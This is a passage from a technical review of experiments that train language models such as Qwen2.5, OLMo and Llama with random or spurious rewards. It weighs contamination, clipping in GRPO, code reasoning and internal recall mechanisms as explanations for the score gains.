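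Mao and colleagues then tested whether the later checkpoint gained more simply because it wrote better rollouts. They collected rollouts from the last pretraining checkpoint and from the first mid-training checkpoint, assigned random rewards, and trained both models on exactly the same material. Each row of the table covers 16 runs:

| Source of the rollouts | Model trained | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
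|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The rise from 13.5% to 80% is unusual. In that row, only three of the 16 runs gained more than 10 points, and nine ended below their starting score. Only one of the six tests that Mao and colleagues had planned remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the mid-training model's score moved further, up or down, with rollouts from the end of pretraining, so the statistical evidence is clearer for larger changes than for larger gains.

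They explain the difference by "reachability", the highest average score a model could reach from its current state with a fixed training budget and a fixed set of permitted training methods. Two models with the same score can differ in reachability. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints both scored 3.5%, but after the same training with correct rewards, one averaged 5.3% and the other 31.1%. Random rewards give a lower bound on reachability when the training has no information about which answers are correct. Since reachability is defined by the average over runs, a single run that reaches 80% is weak evidence of it.

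These problems were new, but familiarity with their type may still matter. OLMo-2's mid-training data included the GSM8K training set and other word problems in the same style, so the model had trained on the procedures shortly before it began to respond to random rewards.

Some of the improvement also depends on how the grading program finds the answer. The main scoring rule looks for a number in several places and, if necessary, takes the last one in the response. A stricter rule counts only a number on its own line after the marker that the prompt requests. Of the 15 random-reward runs that ended at 50% or more under the main rule, 11 scored zero under the strict one. In many cases the models gave correct numbers in the wrong format, so the strict rule understates how well they did the arithmetic.

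A third rule ignores anything the model writes after it starts inventing a new question. Under this rule, the last pretraining checkpoint scored 41.5%, but the first mid-training checkpoint scored 14.5%. Training on the shared rollouts raised the mid-training model to an average of about 39%. The model therefore improved under this rule too, but it may largely have regained an ability it had shown 5 billion tokens earlier. This would resemble Qwen2.5's recovery from the chat template.

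Mao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, the general model, with random rewards. They replaced the training questions with strings of random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The model's average score on the new word problems rose from 44.3% to 50.8%. Four of the eight runs gained more than 10 points, with the best reaching 91.5%. The other four got worse, and one fell to zero. When they removed the instruction too, all scores stayed between 43% and 51%.

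The eight runs show that a Qwen2.5 model can improve substantially on new problems after random rewards, though they are too few to establish a reliable average gain. This is compatible with the RandomCalculation results, which alone might suggest such improvement is impossible, because the word problems are much easier than ten-step expressions.

### Random rewards on models with open training data

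The OLMo models allow a better test of the contamination account than Qwen2.5 because their training data are public. Finished OLMo models have generally not gained from spurious rewards. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Yan and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B and Llama3.1-8B with incorrect rewards and found that accuracy stayed low on six benchmarks and that the models got no better at completing truncated problems. These results fit that account, but the models are weak and may also have had little ability for the training to bring out.

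Clay and colleagues gave random rewards to a version of OLMo 3 already trained to follow instructions. After 400 steps on 100 mathematics problems, its accuracy on GSM8K had dropped from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only 2 or 3 points. So a high starting score was not enough for random rewards to help. Clay and colleagues conclude that such training strengthens a model's existing tendencies, which can help or hurt.

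*Olmo 3* used random rewards to check its data. The developers removed benchmark problems from the reinforcement learning data, trained the base model on the rest with random 0/1 rewards, and saw no gain on any benchmark. They took this as confirmation that the filtering had worked.

The RandomCalculation result supports the contamination explanation, but less strongly than it seems to. OLMo2 did not gain from spurious rewards on MATH-500, even though much of the benchmark's text was in its training data. Random rewards can also raise scores on a clean test. When Mao and colleagues used them to train a late mid-training checkpoint of OLMo 3, its average score on their new word problems rose from 30% to 47.7%, with large gains in four of eight runs.

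## How random rewards could bring out memorised answers, and the rival explanations

A coin-toss reward gives every rollout an expected advantage of zero, so it can't steer a model towards better answers. If training with it reliably raises Qwen2.5's scores, something else in the algorithm must cause the improvement. Wu et al. and Shao et al. both suspect the clipping rule, but disagree about whether it brings out memorised answers or a useful way of solving problems.

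### How clipping can give noise a direction

For each token of a rollout, GRPO tries to increase this quantity:

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Here A is the rollout's advantage, and r is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. The clip ratio ε is 0.2 in most of these studies, so the clip function raises any r below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers any r above 1.2 to 1.2.

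If A is positive, the formula favours making the token more likely, but only until r reaches 1.2. If A is negative, it favours making the token less likely, but only until r falls to 0.8. Under a random reward, positive and negative advantages balance out, and Shao and colleagues derive this average effect:

| Value of r | Push from positive advantages | Push from negative advantages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
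| Below 0.8 | up | none | up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | up | down | none |
| Above 1.2 | none | down | down |

Clipping therefore pushes a token's probability back when it has moved too far. This is possible only because GRPO makes several updates from each batch of rollouts, eight in Shao and colleagues' set-up. At the first update, r is exactly 1 for every token, and it drifts as later updates change the model.

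Clipping favours likely tokens because no probability can exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. It can never reach the upper limit, so clipping never pushes it down. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either. One that starts at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping can push it back down after even a tiny rise. Over many updates, this should concentrate probability on what the model already tends to write. Shao and colleagues found that the average token probability rose during random-reward training with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

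### From likely tokens to memorised answers

Wu and colleagues apply this argument to contamination. In their account, a model that has memorised a MATH-500 answer gives the answer's tokens high probabilities, so clipping favours them. In ten-step RandomCalculation problems, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5 and mostly stays between the clipping limits, where the average push is zero. They add that the model has already memorised the MATH-500 answers when training starts but rarely uses the required answer format, so its score jumps once it learns the format.

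This account has several gaps. Training doesn't push a token at 0.85 up or down on average while its probability stays within the clipping limits, and clipping raises it only after it has fallen below 0.68. Wu and colleagues conclude that training keeps raising the probability of such tokens, but clipping mainly stops it from falling far. Clipping also can't explain how the model learns the format, because Wu and colleagues describe the format as unlikely at first, and clipping works against unlikely tokens. High probabilities aren't specific to memorised text either, since a model also assigns them when a problem is easy or the wording is conventional.

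The model also trained on DeepScaleR, not on MATH-500, so for random rewards to bring out memorised answers, they would have to strengthen a general tendency to recite solutions that carried over to the test. This is possible, because DeepScaleR includes AMC and AIME problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete problems from both contests. Chen and colleagues regard DeepScaleR as clean because Alibaba does not list its sources among Qwen2.5-Math's training sets, but a web crawl could still have included copies.

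### Comparing outputs before and after training

Wu and colleagues also compared the model's responses before and after reinforcement learning. These are the ROUGE-L scores:

| Reward | MATH-500 | RandomCalculation, 5 steps | RandomCalculation, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.193 |
| Random | 0.601 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| Incorrect label | 0.563 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

The model's token probabilities also changed less on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was retrieving memorised answers.

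The difference between the tasks could produce this gap without memorisation. Solutions to competition problems restate the question and use standard phrases, whereas a long calculation is mostly numbers. An early change in a calculation also alters everything after it. In the RandomCalculation runs, the model had also trained on expressions like those in the test, which probably changed its responses more. Correct rewards produce about the same gap (0.555 against 0.193), so the gap is not specific to random rewards.

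Wu and colleagues also note that responses stayed closer to the originals under random rewards than under correct ones. They conclude that random rewards trigger recall, while correct rewards help the model find new solutions. But a similar difference appears on ten-step RandomCalculation, where the model has nothing to recall (0.058, compared with 0.046 on MATH-500). A simpler explanation is that random rewards change the model less. New competition problems would have been a better comparison than arithmetic.

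### Code reasoning

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping amplifies "code reasoning", in which the model works through a problem in Python without running the code. For the problem about the distance between two points, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short program, made up the output 10.816653826391969, and gave the correct answer, 3√13.

Before reinforcement learning, 65.0% of the model's MATH-500 responses contained Python. Of these, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the others, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) Random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. The Llama models and OLMo2-7B do not use Python this way, so clipping cannot amplify this behaviour in them.

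This explanation relies on the same mechanism as Wu and colleagues' account, but the mechanism amplifies a method instead of the answers to particular problems. Unlike memorised answers, a method should also help with new competition problems. The small gains on AIME 2025 therefore favour memorised answers, although those problems may have been too hard.

Shao and colleagues tracked how the model's style changed over 150 steps of random-reward training. These are the results for all 500 problems:

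| Style before → after | Problems | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 268 | 164 | 155 |
| Code → words | 57 | 34 | 41 |
| Words → code | 142 | 34 | 98 |
| Words → words | 33 | 15 | 31 |
| All | 500 | 247 | 325 |

Of the net gain of 78 correct answers, 64 came from problems where the model switched from words to code. But the model also improved on problems that it solved in words both times, so the switch to code can't explain the whole gain. The untrained model is also less prone to trail off into repetition when its responses include code, and rewarding the model only for avoiding repetition raised its score too.

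Experiments that directly changed how much code the model wrote gave mixed results. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B so that only responses without Python could earn a reward. Format rewards then stopped helping, but incorrect labels raised the model's MATH-500 score as much as before. They did not report this test for random rewards, where it would have been most useful.

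Code reasoning and memory may also overlap, as in the AIME 2024 response that presented an answer, probably memorised, as a program's output. Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorised answers can't explain. But when they rewrote the same problem as a different story, the model stopped using code. Its use of code therefore seems to depend on familiar wording, even when it has not memorised the answer.

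### Conflicting results on clipping

Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) reject clipping as the cause. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

They also calculate that, with their settings, the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the calculation compares only the sizes of the two parts, not their directions. A small correction that always favours the same tokens can add up over hundreds of steps, while larger random changes largely cancel out.

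Shao and colleagues had found the opposite. In their main comparison, random rewards raised the score with clipping but gave no robust gain without it over 650 steps. They removed clipping either by deleting it from the formula or by changing the batch sizes, in two different ways, so that each batch produced only one update. The batch-size changes also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could itself explain why those runs improved less.

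Deleting clipping from the formula kept the number of updates the same. Shao and colleagues repeated this with several random seeds. The results varied widely, and some runs reached high scores. The two groups therefore agree that a model can improve without clipping, but disagree about whether clipping makes improvement more reliable. Individual runs differ too much for a few of them to show which group is right.

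Chen and colleagues suggest that prompts may explain part of the disagreement. They say Shao and colleagues left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, but Shao and colleagues list that instruction in their default prompt. *Checking the Checkers* also attributes the conflicting results to differences in prompts, clipping and models.

Chen and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when a model's choices are more varied. Clipping lowered entropy during random-reward training and removing it raised entropy, yet scores could improve in both cases. This also counts against a simple amplification explanation, because a model can apparently improve without concentrating on its most likely responses.

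### Do stronger models gain more?

Chen and colleagues instead attribute the gains to model strength. They measure how much credit correct answers lose when a coin toss replaces accurate grading. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct. With accurate grading the mean reward is 0.75, so each correct rollout scores 0.25 above the mean, and together they score 3. More generally, if n of G rollouts are correct, the expected loss from random grading is:

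n(G − n) / G

The loss is 4 when 8 of 16 rollouts are correct, 3 when 12 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that mislabelled answers harm stronger models less and that these models are more likely to improve.

The formula helps explain why scores fluctuate less in stronger models, but not why scores rise. The expected loss equals the credit that accurate grading would have given, so stronger models lose less only because they had less to gain. With 12 correct rollouts, accurate grading gives them a credit of 3, and random grading takes away 3 on average, leaving none.

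In more informative experiments, Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the updates grew out of control and the score collapsed. The model also improved in a run with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker and may be contaminated, did not gain as much.

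They present this as evidence that contamination does not explain the gains. But they also say that R1-Distill-Llama-8B's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. If so, the model isn't a clean test, although Wu and colleagues' truncation test found little sign of memorisation in the base model, Llama3.1-8B.

The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems instead of DeepScaleR, its score fluctuated without improving much. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B did improve when trained on AIME problems, at least early on. These results fit the idea that random rewards help when a model already solves most of its training problems.

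### Looking for recall inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, published at ICML 2026, Yan and colleagues examined the internals of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after Shao and colleagues had trained it with spurious rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. During training with incorrect labels, the perplexity of correct MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text rose. In Llama, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret the pattern in Qwen as a shift from reasoning to recall. But correct answers should also become more predictable if the model gets better at the problems or at the answer format.

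They next copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, and checked whether the correct answers returned. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. From this and other measurements, they conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of memorised answers and that later layers adapt to the result.

These experiments depend on which problems count as memorised. Yan and colleagues treat a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This would include problems that the model could already solve but got wrong because of the chat template.

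In one test on leaked MATH-500 problems, the trained model scored 98%. Restoring the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20 lowered its score to 86%. But the untrained model scored 78% on the same problems, even though the set was defined to include only problems it got wrong. Either the test conditions differed or the model's answers vary a lot between attempts.

The most targeted experiment used a detector in layer 19 that scores each problem for signs of leakage. If the score passed a high threshold, Yan and colleagues halved the activity of 50 selected neurons in that layer. They ran this on 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right:

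| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Detector fired, answer became wrong | 19 |
| Detector fired, answer stayed correct | 60 |
| Detector did not fire | 49 |

The 19 lost answers are evidence that these neurons contribute to some of the gain. The model might recall the other 109 through a different mechanism, but they might equally come from better formatting or reasoning. Yan and colleagues attribute the trained model's small gains on LiveMathBench to formatting and existing ability, which could also explain many of the MATH-500 answers.

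The intervention changed no answers on LiveMathBench because the detector never fired there, so the neurons kept their normal activity. This result therefore provides little evidence about whether the same neurons help with new problems. Yan and colleagues got more useful evidence by scaling selected neurons on every problem, without the detector. In layer 18, this changed accuracy on the supposedly leaked benchmarks by about 4 points in either direction, with no consistent pattern on LiveMathBench.

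Yan and colleagues also count MinervaMath as contaminated, largely because its score changed so much after spurious training. Wu and colleagues found almost no sign of contamination in it with their truncation test, though the long endings make that weak evidence. Restoring layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on the selected MinervaMath problems from 88% to 72%, a larger drop than on MATH-500. If MinervaMath is not contaminated, these layers must do more than retrieve memorised answers.

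### Gains on tasks without signs of contamination

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that random rewards work when a model is already good at a task, whether or not it has seen the test. (The lead author, Haoze Wu, is not the Wu of the contamination study.) The paper calls this existing ability "model-task alignment" and measures it by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

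They trained the general model Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The training data was DeepScaleR for mathematics and logic puzzles for the other tasks. The tests included KOR-Bench, which gives the model unfamiliar rules to apply. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama3.1-8B could exactly complete any of the truncated questions from its Operation problems, so there is no sign of contamination. Both trained models had high pass@k on KOR-Bench's Operation and Counterfactual problems.

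| Model and test | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Counterfactual | 17.2% | 30.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH (general reasoning) | 45.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |

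Qwen2.5-7B gained more from random rewards on Operation than on MATH-500, and even Llama improved on Operation. On most tasks with low pass@k, random rewards changed scores little or lowered them. These results and the gains Mao and colleagues reported on new word problems are good evidence that random rewards can work without contamination.

Some of the gain may come from making the model's answers more consistent. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B would have scored 46.0% on Operation and 54.2% on MATH-500 if it had given the most common of 16 sampled answers. Training with random rewards raised its scores slightly above both figures. But Llama would have scored 46.3% on MATH-500 by the same method, and random rewards made it worse, so they don't always help a model whose most common answers are often right.

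The results also don't include the variation across random seeds, which matters because random-reward runs vary so much. They do not show that ability caused the original gain on MATH-500, where Qwen2.5 is both capable and contaminated.

Qwen2.5-7B's results are a problem for the code-reasoning account. Shao and colleagues found that the model used code in 92.2% of its MATH-500 responses, but its accuracy was 39.9% with code and 61.5% without. If random rewards only amplified the model's most common approach, its score should have fallen, but it rose by 16.7 points in *Mirage or Method?*.
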